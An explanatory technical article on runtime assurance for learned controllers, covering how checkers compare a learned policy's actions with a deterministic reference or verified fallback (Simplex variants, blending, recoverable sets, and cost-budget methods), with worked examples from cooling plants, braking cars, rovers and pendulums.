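# Checking a learned policy's actions against a deterministic reference algorithm at runtime

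## The parts of a runtime comparison

Runtime comparison lets a machine-learning model control a process while a conventional program serves as a check on it. The model, called the learned policy, is trained from data and proposes an action based on what it observes. The conventional program, called the reference algorithm, is designed by hand for the same task and always produces the same output for the same input. A third component, the checker, examines the learned policy's proposal before it takes effect and accepts it, replaces it, or mixes it with the reference action. Researchers have built such systems for cooling plants, mobile robots, spacecraft and cars, usually under the name runtime assurance.

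Keeping both programs makes sense because each has a strength the other lacks. Classical controllers come with proofs of stability but are conservative, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, while learned controllers perform well but lack such proofs. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace the idea of combining them to Simplex, a design that engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers safely on critical systems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still use Simplex as the bottom layer of their plan for robots and vehicles that rely on large general-purpose models. Researchers still disagree about how much authority the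 conventional algorithm should have.

### One decision, from sensor to equipment

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane used a learned policy to control the chillers at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The reference algorithm was the existing rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, which switches equipment on and off and sets target temperatures and flows.

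Every five minutes the policy received 50 sensor measurements and generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a list of twelve settings such as water temperature, pump flow and the number of chillers to run. It threw out candidates that broke fixed limits on the settings, then any that were forecast to break a limit on the plant's behaviour. From the rest it usually picked the candidate with the best energy forecast, but about one time in twenty it tried a promising action whose forecast was less certain. The building management system then applied its own safety checks and could alter the action before passing it to the equipment.

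When a checker rejects a proposed action, the system runs a fallback instead. In these buildings, the fallback and the reference algorithm were the same program, the Sequence of Operations. It ran the plant by default and took over again if the policy broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or found no allowable action. In some other systems, the fallback and the reference algorithm are different. The safe controller in a Simplex design often just stops the machine, as Nesti and colleagues note, so it doesn't attempt the original task.

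In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) reduce the checker's job to one rule: it executes the proposed action if that action is in the admitted set, and otherwise engages the fallback. They also require that the learned policy have no other route to the equipment, since it could then bypass the checker. This condition is easy to overlook in a real installation.

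### What "deterministic" secures

Reference algorithms can be very simple. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes one designed to hold a building at 22°C. It raises the setpoint by half a degree if the observed temperature is 21.2°C or lower, lowers it by half a degree if the temperature is 22.8°C or higher, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Anyone can read this rule, work out by hand what it will do at 20°C, and test it at every tenth of a degree. Reading it also reveals a small flaw in the printed conditions, which overlap at exactly 21.2°C. Two instructions apply at that temperature, one to raise the setpoint and one to leave it alone, so a programmer has to choose between them.

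The rule also adjusts the previous setpoint, so the thermometer reading alone does not determine its output. Two buildings at 21.0°C will get different setpoints if their previous setpoints differed. *Determinism*, an article in a computing journal, says that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour. A checker therefore needs to give the reference algorithm its whole input, including any state kept from earlier steps. Otherwise the two actions may differ only because the two programs had different information.

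A learned policy can be deterministic too, since a trained network with frozen weights and no random sampling always returns the same output for the same input. Some learned policies do sample, such as the robot policies in *RESETTLE* (2026), which can produce two different proposals from one observation. The larger advantage of a hand-designed rule is that a person can see why it gives an answer and predict its answer to an untried input.

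A repeatable answer is not necessarily correct. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) measured repeatability and correctness separately in language-model agents working through fixed office tasks. On a loan-loss calculation, one unconstrained model followed its most common sequence of steps exactly in only 42 of 100 runs, yet its success rate was at least 97%. Most of the variation was in how the model worded its plan. Dhage writes that "a run can be deterministic and wrong, or correct and non-reproducible".

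A repeatable failure disrupted UK air traffic control on 28 August 2023, when a flight plan with a rare combination of six attributes reached the software that converts flight plans for the country's airspace system. The primary system could not process the plan and shut itself down, as designed, to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup had separate hardware and its own power supply, but it "applied the same logic to the flight plan with the same result", according to a report by NATS, the air traffic provider, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority (2024). Both systems were out within 20 seconds, and automatic processing did not return for about six hours. A deterministic copy protects against broken hardware but not against errors in the logic it shares with the original. A reference can also be incomplete in other ways, such as by responding too late or too cautiously.

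### Accepting, rejecting and blending

Suppose the reference algorithm sets a cooling system to 21 degrees, the model proposes 23, and the checker tolerates a difference of 1 degree. The proposal is 2 degrees away, so the checker refuses it. The checker can then either execute the reference's 21 or move the proposal to 22, the nearest value within the tolerance. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls the first correction "action replacement" and the second "action projection" when it moves an unsafe action to the closest safe one.

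Blending executes something between the two actions. In the formula that Jäger and colleagues give, the executed action is (1 − σ) × proposal + σ × reference, where σ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the system nears a safety boundary. With σ at one half, the cooling system gets 22 degrees. The match with projection is a coincidence of the numbers, as other proposals show:

| Model proposes | Distance from 21 | Replace if outside tolerance | Move to edge of tolerance | Blend with σ = ½ |
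|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6 | 0.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| 23 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| 25 | 4 | 21 | 22 | 23 |

Blending the proposal with the reference at a fixed weight changes proposals that were already acceptable, and the result can still fall outside the tolerance when the proposal is far from the reference. To keep the result within 1 degree of the reference when the proposal is *d* degrees away, the weight on the reference, σ, must be at least 1 − 1/*d*. If the reference is 21 degrees, σ must be at least one half for a proposal of 23 and three quarters for a proposal of 25.

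Averaging makes sense for temperatures but not for many other actions. If the learned policy steers left around an obstacle and the reference steers right, the average is straight ahead, into the obstacle. Jäger and colleagues list such cancellation among the weaknesses of blending, along with the risk that the mixture settles into a state that neither controller would choose. They also find blended control hard to certify, and a designer who wants a proof may have to bring in the conservative controller earlier than the situation requires.

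Replacing an unsafe action outright can work better than correcting it more gently. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and a scheme that limits the policy to safe actions from the start. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. They tested only pendulum and quadrotor stabilisation, so the ranking may not carry over to a cooling plant.

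### Distance between actions, difference between outcomes

So far the checker has measured the distance between two actions. This takes little compute and needs no forecast, but it assumes that the distance is meaningful and that similar actions have similar effects. The chiller policy's action combined degrees, gallons per minute and whole numbers of pumps, so somebody has to decide how many gallons per minute count as much as one degree. For choices such as which machine to run, there may be no natural distance.

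An outcome-based checker instead compares the actions' predicted consequences. If the forecast for a mild evening shows that a setting of 23 would keep the room comfortable and use less electricity than 21, the checker would accept the proposal that the 1-degree tolerance blocked. On another day it might refuse 21.8, which is within the tolerance, because equipment in the room overheats above 21.5.

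In a real cooling system described by Luo and colleagues, chilled water had to stay at or below 45°F at a main supply sensor. A second sensor, inside a chiller, read 2°F higher than the main one, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F. The policy learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. A checker that capped the setpoint at 45°F would have blocked this action even though its result was allowed.

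A runtime check can cover consequences well beyond the next few minutes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a checker that tests whether the rest of the trip is still feasible after a driving command. The vehicle must still be able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, so a collision-free manoeuvre can fail the test.

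Supplying the forecast is difficult. Luo and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten neural networks to predict energy use and 24 constrained quantities, and they made the check stricter wherever the networks disagreed. In early versions, the networks' predictions often did not depend on the proposed action at all. The training data came largely from the Sequence of Operations, which had made many of the same choices throughout. Data from such a consistent reference algorithm contains little evidence of what other choices would do, so it is a poor basis for judging them.

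Either kind of comparison can make two kinds of error. A false rejection blocks an acceptable proposal, like the 23 degrees on a mild evening, and a false acceptance lets through one that the checker should have blocked. Widening a distance tolerance reduces false rejections but risks more false acceptances. False acceptances can happen even when the two programs agree, because a stuck thermometer can lead both to choose 21 in an overheating room.

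Some checkers rule out false acceptances by design but reject some safe actions as a result. Krasowski and colleagues describe a safety function that computes a deliberately oversized set containing every state the system could reach after an action. It approves the action only if all of those states are safe and leave a safe way to continue, so the approved actions are a subset of the safe ones. This holds only if the model covers everything the real system can do, and the method can't be used without such a model.

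### Why rejecting every difference is useless

The simplest checker has a tolerance of zero. It executes the learned policy's proposed action if that action equals the reference action, and otherwise executes the reference action. Either way, the equipment receives the action the reference algorithm would have chosen. Given the same starting state, weather and load, the system therefore reaches the same state at every step as it would under the reference algorithm alone, so the learned policy has no effect.

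*Paired-Outcome Learning for Selective Spacecraft Attitude Capture under Torque Limits* (2026) includes a formal statement about a selector that chooses once per manoeuvre between a baseline controller and alternatives. If the selector picks the baseline, the whole executed trajectory equals the baseline trajectory, given the same starting state, measurements and timing. In all 31 test cases where the selector rejected the alternatives, the simulated trajectories matched in every logged value. This equivalence is useful for an individual rejection, but if the system falls back to the baseline at every disagreement, the learned policy never changes its behaviour.

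In the cooling trials, a checker with zero tolerance would have eliminated the energy savings. The Sequence of Operations held its target for condenser water constant, while the learned policy usually chose a lower one. This increased the load on the cooling towers but reduced the load on the chillers, and total power use fell. Over three months at each site, energy savings were about 9% and 13% compared with a reference that engineers had tuned beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this as two field experiments and not a broad rollout, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites later savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a working data centre.

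Comparing the two sets of decisions can still help as a diagnostic. Luo and colleagues compared them regularly, and several times found the Sequence of Operations taking actions that the learned policy would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed them, so they relaxed the constraints. But this use suits engineers reading logs. A checker that has to act within minutes or milliseconds needs some basis for accepting a difference.

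A tolerance is the most direct way to decide when the checker should intervene. *RESETTLE* scores the disagreement between pairs of proposals on training inputs and intervenes when disagreement exceeds the 95th percentile of those scores. Both proposals come from the learned policy, but a designer could set a threshold for the policy's distance from a reference algorithm in the same way. Such a threshold controls how often the checker intervenes under familiar conditions, but it does not ensure that intervening helps.

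A runtime check can also base its decision to intervene on a forecast of an action's consequences, or on a record of past performance instead. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) replays the same scenarios with a learned network controller and with reference heuristics, looks for states where the learned controller consistently does worse, and records the direction of the error. At runtime, the protection can then leave an action unchanged or make it less or more aggressive.

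The checker can also choose an action that neither program proposed, such as stopping. Whether this helps depends on the machine. A slow delivery robot can usually stop safely, but in the inverted pendulum that Nesti and colleagues tested, the safety requirement was to keep the pole balanced, so switching off would have violated it. A checker that stops too readily can also keep the machine from completing its task, so *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms and task success alongside safety.

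These choices have led designers to several views of the reference's authority. In the Simplex view, a proven fallback takes control only when waiting longer could make recovery impossible. Under a cost budget, the learned policy may depart from the reference as long as its cost stays within an agreed margin of what the reference would have incurred. In a third view, designers use past comparisons to determine which algorithm to trust in a given situation. Some builders of self-driving cars think a checker should test the planned trajectory against explicit rules, without a second system that drives.

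## Handing control to a proven fallback before it is too late

The Simplex approach pairs a learned policy with a fallback program simple enough to verify, such as one that only brakes. Nobody can yet verify a large learned policy for every situation it may encounter, but if the fallback works and the checker switches to it in time, the system stays safe whatever action the policy outputs.

### Origins in factory upgrades

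Simplex began with the problem of factories keeping outdated software because replacing it was too risky, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. In one of their examples, a research department improved a production process on a pilot plant, but the line manager wouldn't install the change. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

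Critical systems of the time usually ran copies of a program on several computers and used the majority's output. If an improved program was installed on a minority of the computers, the old copies outvoted it and it had no effect. If it was installed on a majority, a bug in it could bring down the system. Sha and colleagues call this the "upgrade paradox". A checker that rejects every action that differs from the reference likewise keeps a learned policy's improvements from having any effect.

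Sha and colleagues monitored the plant instead of comparing the controllers' outputs, because two controllers may give different commands and still both meet the requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin can both keep passengers alive. A trusted safety unit handles all of the new controller's communication with the outside and can hold the plant in a safe state. They kept the comparison with a reference controller only as an optional diagnostic. They expected the two outputs to agree most when the plant was far from its target, since any reasonable controller would then push hard in the same direction.

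A demonstration of the Simplex architecture used an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug, and their changes could improve the pole's control but not worsen it. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a process for making thin films.

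Simplex combines an unverified controller (here the learned policy), a simple verified fallback, and a checker that switches between them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, one slow and verified, the other fast and unverified. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list but not alter its items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct no matter how the fast program works.

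A checker can work out whether a steering command would leave the aircraft in a condition from which the simple controller could recover, even though it can't confirm that the command is right the way it can confirm that a list is sorted. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller is supposed to stay within the stability limits of a second controller. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in use for more than 25 years.

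The fallback doesn't have to attempt the original task, so it might only hover, slow down or abort. Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority.

### The rule and its proof

The checker's decision depends on the recoverable set, *R*. No state in *R* is unsafe, and if the fallback takes over anywhere in *R*, the system stays in *R* for as long as the fallback is in control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines *R* as the largest set with these properties, but a smaller one also works.

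Let Δ be the time between decisions, and let Reach(*x*, *a*, Δ) be every state the system could pass through if it starts in state *x* and carries out action *a* until the next decision, including the state at that decision. The rule is:

accept *a* in state *x* only if Reach(*x*, *a*, Δ) ⊆ *R*; otherwise run the fallback.

We can prove by induction that this keeps the system safe. Suppose the system is in *R* at some decision. If the checker accepts the proposal, every state up to and including the next decision is in *R*, by the rule. If it rejects it, the fallback keeps the system in *R*, by the definition of *R*. Either way, the system is safe throughout the interval and is in *R* again at the next decision. If it started in *R*, it is therefore safe at all times.

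The proof uses no fact about the learned policy, which may be badly trained, faulty or under an attacker's control. Its assumptions are all about the other parts:

- The system starts in *R*.
- The checker knows the current state, or at least a set of states that is certain to contain it. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers observe the full state, and warn that reconstructing it from past readings is error-prone.
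- The reachable set covers everything the real system might do, including the effects of wind, delays and moving obstacles.
- The fallback performs on the real machine as it did in the proof.
- The checker and the fallback always finish on time, and a fault in the learned policy can't corrupt them.

Designers err towards a small estimate of *R* and give up some performance, because with too large an estimate the checker could accept a proposal that leads somewhere the fallback can't recover from. If the estimate is too small, the checker rejects some proposals that the fallback could have recovered from, but the proof still holds as long as the fallback never leaves the estimated set.

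### A car and a stopped obstacle

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and the checker decides every 0.5 seconds. A car at speed *v* that brakes at rate *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), so this car needs 400/12, or 33.3 metres. The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is at least the stopping distance.

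If the learned policy proposes to hold its speed, the car would travel 10 metres before the next decision and then need 33.3 metres to stop. The checker therefore accepts the action only if the gap is at least 43.3 metres. It accepts at 45 metres, because 35 metres would remain at the next decision. It rejects at 42 metres, because only 32 would remain. The fallback then brakes immediately and stops the car with 8.7 metres left.

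The same calculation works for other proposals at 20 m/s:

| Proposal for the next 0.5 s | Distance travelled | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance afterwards | Smallest gap accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 36.75 m | 47.0 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 43.3 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 9.75 m | 19 m/s | 30.1 m | 39.8 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 9.25 m | 17 m/s | 24.1 m | 33.3 m |

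The checker tests whether the fallback could still stop the car after the proposed action, regardless of how much that action differs from the fallback's. At a gap of 50 metres, the learned policy may accelerate even though the fallback would brake as hard as it can, a difference of 8 m/s². At 42 metres, the checker rejects holding speed, although this is closer to the fallback's action. A checker that required the policy to stay close to this fallback would bring the car to a halt on an empty road.

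The learned policy can also avoid a rejection by braking early. At 42 metres it can brake gently at 2 m/s² and keep control. If the checker decided every 0.1 seconds instead, the policy could keep its speed until the gap shrank to 35.3 metres. All of these figures assume a dry road on which the car can brake at 6 m/s², so they are too optimistic for a wet one.

### Finding the recoverable set

Most machines' recoverable sets can't be written as a single formula like the car's. Jäger and colleagues group the existing methods into three families. The first derives a simple switching condition in advance and looks only one control period ahead. The second computes a fixed region in advance, often an ellipsoid, which is quick to test but leaves out many recoverable states. The third computes proofs while the machine is running, which permits more proposed actions but may take too long.

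Their own method, designed for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement, does most of its computation in advance. They compute a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. At runtime, the checker uses only the sets for the curvatures the robot may meet while the fallback is recovering, and requires the predicted state to lie in all of them. A robot on a gentle left-hand bend therefore doesn't have to meet the requirements for a sharp right-hand one.

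On the robot's computer, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. For a simulator with effects that those equations left out, Jäger and colleagues had to find a suitable prediction horizon by experiment. Tests on the real robot showed that this horizon was about right. The guarantee for the physical robot depends partly on this horizon, which can't be derived from the proof.

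The method in *An Adaptive, Provable Correct Simplex Architecture* (2025) starts with a verified set of recoverable states and extends it at runtime by calculating which other states are recoverable. This reduces unnecessary switches to the fallback but requires more computation while the machine is moving. The test cases include autonomous driving on a race track.

### When nobody can verify the fallback

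Full braking is a poor fallback for an aircraft, and it may not be enough for a group of robots that have to avoid one another. A planner that searches for an escape route at each moment may do better, but proving in advance that it always succeeds is much harder. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), whose title abbreviates "cyber-physical systems", drops the requirement for an advance proof. In its design, Black-Box Simplex, the checker tests the fallback's plan before each decision that relies on it:

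1. The learned policy proposes a command for the next interval.
2. The fallback plans the commands that would follow, beginning where the proposal would leave the system.
3. The checker simulates the proposal and the plan as one sequence. The sequence passes if it is permanently safe, which means that the system is safe throughout and remains safe afterwards, like a parked car.
4. If the sequence passes, the system executes the proposal and stores the rest of the plan.
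5. If it fails, the system executes the next command in the plan it stored most recently.

In the car example, the sequence at 45 metres is to hold speed for half a second and then brake to a stop. The simulated car stops 1.7 metres before the obstacle, so the sequence passes. At the next decision, the gap is 35 metres, and a proposal to hold speed again fails the check. The car then starts its stored braking plan. It would do so even if the fallback had since crashed or produced a useless new plan, because the checker had already tested the stored one.

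The safety proof is again by induction, this time on the stored plan. The system must start with a permanently safe plan. If it accepts an action, it replaces the stored plan with another that has passed the test, and if it rejects one, it runs the stored plan's next command and the rest of the plan is still safe. A bad fallback can therefore miss an existing escape route and cause a false rejection, but it can't make the system unsafe.

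Black-Box Simplex relies on the checker's model rather than the fallback's design, so it needs an accurate simulation and enough time to run it. Jäger and colleagues point out that runtime proofs may also miss their deadlines on small onboard computers. The system can follow a stored plan when the checker misses a deadline, but a checker that is often late will often interrupt the learned policy unnecessarily.

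The case studies in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* used two kinds of fallback that are hard to verify. One was model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan over a short forecast. It kept robots safe as they coordinated their movements. The other used neural networks, which prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally producing unsafe commands.

### Giving control back

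The original Simplex could not automatically return control to a controller it had rejected. According to Phan and colleagues, the controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. This suits the testing of an upgrade, since somebody has to fix the bug anyway, but it suits a learned policy less well because one poor proposal in an hour of good driving would leave the car under fallback control for the rest of the trip.

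Returning control to the learned policy as soon as a proposal passes can cause chattering, in which the two controllers repeatedly take over from each other. Suppose the car's learned policy always proposes holding the current speed. The checker accepts this when the gap is 45 metres, then rejects the next six proposals while the fallback slows the car from 20 to 2 m/s, leaving a gap of 2 metres. Holding 2 m/s for half a second would use 1 metre and leave 1 metre, which is more than the 0.33 metres needed to stop, so the checker accepts and the car releases its brakes. Half a second later, the checker rejects the same proposal and the car brakes again.

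All of this is safe. The induction proof allows any pattern of switching, and the car stops 0.67 metres before the obstacle. But the passengers get a jolt for no benefit, and a machine that makes hundreds of decisions a second could switch far more often. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety filters, which adjust each unsafe command slightly instead of handing over control. Near a safety boundary, small movements turn the correction on and off, which makes control rough and wears out the equipment.

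The usual solution is to make it harder for the untrusted controller to regain control than to keep it. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, defines a "safer" region inside the safe one. The fallback has to bring the robot into this inner region before the checker returns control. Desai and colleagues developed the framework for a surveillance drone whose off-the-shelf controller flew well most of the time but overshot at high speed and hit obstacles. Such a controller is worth keeping only if it regains control after each difficult manoeuvre.

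Phan and colleagues propose two tests for returning control. One simulates the learned policy for several steps and returns control only if the checker would accept all of them. With a four-step test, the car above would keep braking at 2 m/s, because holding that speed for two seconds would take it 4 metres and only 2 metres remain. The other test requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary. Their printed formula uses the largest distance to a state where the checker would switch, but their description uses the smallest, so an implementation should follow the description.

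Their simulated rover travelled at up to 0.8 m/s and could brake at 1.6 m/s², and its fallback had to stop it at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. At full speed, a state was recoverable if the nearest obstacle was at least 0.41 metres away, including a 0.01-metre allowance for gaps between the sensors. The learned policy regained control only when the clearance was at least 0.81 metres, which ensured that the next four steps would not trigger another switch.

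The margin affects comfort and performance more than safety. Returning control to the policy early can't invalidate the induction proof as long as the checker examines every proposal. Phan and colleagues also found that behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact margin. If the checker's guarantee is only statistical, though, each return creates another chance for a bad proposal to pass.

Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned policy once the robot is well inside an ellipsoid around its intended path, where the fallback is certain to converge. They argue that the robot then remains stable under any pattern of switching, so no minimum waiting time between switches is needed. But the ellipsoid's certificate covers only motion under the fallback, and an arbitrary learned policy may still drive the robot outwards. A better supported claim is that the checker will call the fallback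 again before the robot leaves the recoverable set. Their design can also switch between several fallbacks, but only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so this switching eventually stops.

### Learning from a rejection

A policy that regains control unchanged may repeat its mistake. Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, retrains the policy while the fallback is in control. At every step the policy still computes the action it would have taken, and a simulator predicts the result one step ahead. The training algorithm penalises the action if it would have been unrecoverable, and otherwise rewards it for performance. The physical system executes only the fallback's actions, so the policy can learn from dangerous actions that are never carried out.

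In the rover study, the learned policy had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The checker switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues tested the policy without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs before retraining and 8 after, and reached the target in 865 runs before and 970 after. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. Retraining concentrated on the situations the policy handled badly, which seldom came up in ordinary training.

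The second study concerned an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback turns off the pump but can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the checker has to act before an excessive dose takes effect. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policy. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining, and in none after only 61 updates.

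That result shows that retraining can repair a very poor controller in a simulated patient. It is weaker evidence about a good controller or a real patient, whose body may respond differently from the model used to label the training examples. The rover results are better evidence about good controllers because that policy was already competent, but the obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing.

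Phan and colleagues also found that a fallback can prevent a policy from learning from its mistakes during training. They trained policies for an inverted pendulum in two ways. In one, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable action, and the policy learned only from the replacement. In the other, the policy received a penalty for its own action. When tested without the fallback, policies trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, usually after about 15 steps, while those trained the second way did so in none. A designer who trains a policy behind a checker therefore needs to record the actions the policy proposes as well as those the machine takes.

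### Two machines on the bench

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on physical hardware, where the assumptions of the proof are harder to meet. They ran the learned policy and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one computer, so a crash or intrusion in one would not spread to the other. The checker monitored the state of the machine being controlled and whether the learned policy's commands arrived on time.

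The first test machine was a rotary inverted pendulum, controlled by a small neural network with a standard linear controller as its fallback. The checker computed an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and arm. A value below 1 meant the fallback could certainly recover. At 1 the fallback took over, and the neural network regained control only when the index fell below 0.1. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network began to lose control of it, the fallback steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

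The checker ran every 2 milliseconds but tested only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires predicting the next state. Without that prediction, a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the fallback reacted. They left it out because time was short (the slowest exchange with the neural network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available) and because their estimate of the set was cautious enough to leave a margin. The problem never occurred in their experiments. Leaving out the prediction was reasonable engineering, but it means that the induction proof doesn't apply to this pendulum, and its safety depends on the margin and the tests.

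The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about 2 metres wide. Instead of calculating a recoverable set for it, Nesti and colleagues defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a speed limit of 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone the rover stopped, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. Because the wheels slipped on the floor, the team chose the limits by experiment and tested them by driving the rover at a wall at close to its maximum speed of 3 m/s.

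When a cardboard box was thrown in front of the moving rover, the checker ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond sensor cycle. Another test imitated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, which normally stayed within 1 m/s. The rover began to weave and came closer to the walls, and the outer zones slowed it down. It completed the course without a safety stop.

The zones at the rover's sides gave less protection than the one in front. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a narrow corridor. They argued that this was acceptable because the network never commanded more than 1 m/s. But Simplex is meant to work without such assumptions about the learned policy, and the simulated attack violated this one. A stricter design would size the side zones for the fastest command that could reach the motors, or put a hard speed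 limit on the motors.

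## Limiting how much worse than the reference the learned policy may do

Simplex keeps a machine out of states that its fallback could not recover from. In many tasks, though, a poor decision only wastes money. A power plant that ramps its turbines up and down too often stays safe but costs more to run. Here, a designer can let the learned policy act freely as long as its total cost stays within a fixed multiple of what the reference algorithm's decisions would have cost.

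The limit applies to the running total, so a policy that has done better than the reference so far can take a step that does worse now but helps later. The reference has to perform the whole task, because a car that only brakes would be a meaningless benchmark for a car that has to reach a destination.

### Consistency and robustness

This approach is based on the theory of learning-augmented algorithms, which use a model's advice without relying on it being correct. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) traces the current line of work to two papers from 2018. Researchers judge such an algorithm by the ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost. Consistency is this ratio when the advice is good, and robustness is the highest it can get when the advice is arbitrarily bad. Lower is better for both. An algorithm that always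 follows the advice has a perfect consistency of 1, but its cost under bad advice has no limit.

Papers define "best" differently. *Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares costs with the offline optimum, the lowest-cost sequence of actions possible with full knowledge of the future. *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems* (Christianson, Shen and Wierman, 2023) measures consistency against the cost of the advice itself. The two benchmarks are the same when the advice is perfect. But if the optimum is 100 and the advice costs 120, an algorithm with a consistency of 1.1 relative to the advice may incur a cost of up to 132.

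Robustness also depends on the reference. If the reference's cost is never more than 3 times the optimum, and the combined system's cost is never more than 1.1 times the reference's, the combined system stays within 3.3 times the optimum. If the reference has no worst-case guarantee, the combined system is only guaranteed to stay within 1.1 times the reference's cost.

Benomar and Perchet, in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, add a third property, smoothness: performance declines gradually as the advice gets worse. They point out that algorithms with the best trade-off between consistency and robustness sometimes lack it. Smoothness matters because most learned policies are neither perfect nor arbitrarily bad.

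### A budget with a reserve

Suppose a designer allows the system to cost at most 10% more than the reference. Let λ be the permitted excess, so λ = 0.1 and the limit after each step is 1.1 times the reference's total cost so far. The reference costs 10 per step, and the learned policy's total cost after three steps is 24. After step four the reference's total will be 40, so the limit will be 44. The checker rejects a proposed action that costs 25, because it would bring the policy's total to 49. An action that costs 20 would bring the total exactly to the limit.

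Spending the full 20 could still be a mistake, because the learned policy may have left the system in a different position from the reference's, and moving between positions costs money. Suppose returning to the reference's position costs 2, and in step five the reference stays where it is and spends nothing. The limit is still 44 and the system has already spent 44, so even copying the reference would exceed the limit. Li and colleagues show that a limit on running cost alone can leave the checker with no permitted action in this way.

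The remedy is to reserve 2 at step four, which leaves at most 44 − 24 − 2 = 18 for that step and keeps the total at or below 42. If the reference incurs no cost in step five, the system can return to the reference's position at a cost of 2, for a total of at most 44, which is the limit. If the reference incurs a cost of 10, copying it costs 12 and brings the total to at most 54, under a new limit of 55.

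The policy may spend 18 in one step even though the reference spends 10, because it has saved money earlier. This is reasonable for electricity bills, but a cost budget is a poor defence against accidents, because safe driving earlier shouldn't make a later collision acceptable.

### Robustness-Constrained Learning

Li and colleagues turn the budget into a rule for continuous actions, such as charging rates, in a method called Robustness-Constrained Learning (RCL). Each action has a hitting cost, which depends on current conditions, and a switching cost, which grows with the square of the change from earlier actions. At every step:

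1. The reference computes its action from its own history, as if it had been in control from the start.
2. The learned policy computes its proposal from its own earlier proposals and the information received so far.
3. The checker works out the allowed set, which contains every action that satisfies the cost constraint below.
4. The system executes the allowed action nearest to the proposal. If the proposal is in the allowed set, the system executes it unchanged.

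When costs are known immediately, the constraint on an action *x* is:

system's cost so far, including *x* + reserve(*x*) ≤ (1 + λ) × reference's cost so far.

The reserve has to be larger than the switching cost of returning immediately to the reference's position, because the switching cost grows with the square of the change. Suppose the switching cost is half the squared change, the reference is at 0 and the system is at −1. Returning to 0 now would incur a switching cost of 0.5. But if the reference next moves to 1, its switching cost is 0.5, while the system has to move from −1 to 1 to catch up, which has a switching cost of 2. The difference is 1.5, three times the switching cost of returning immediately.

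For this switching cost, RCL sets the reserve at (1 + 1/λ₀) times the squared distance between *x* and the reference's action, where λ₀ = √(1 + λ) − 1. The multiplier is about 3.4 when λ = 1 and about 21.5 when λ = 0.1. A small λ therefore keeps the system close to the reference unless the system has built up substantial savings.

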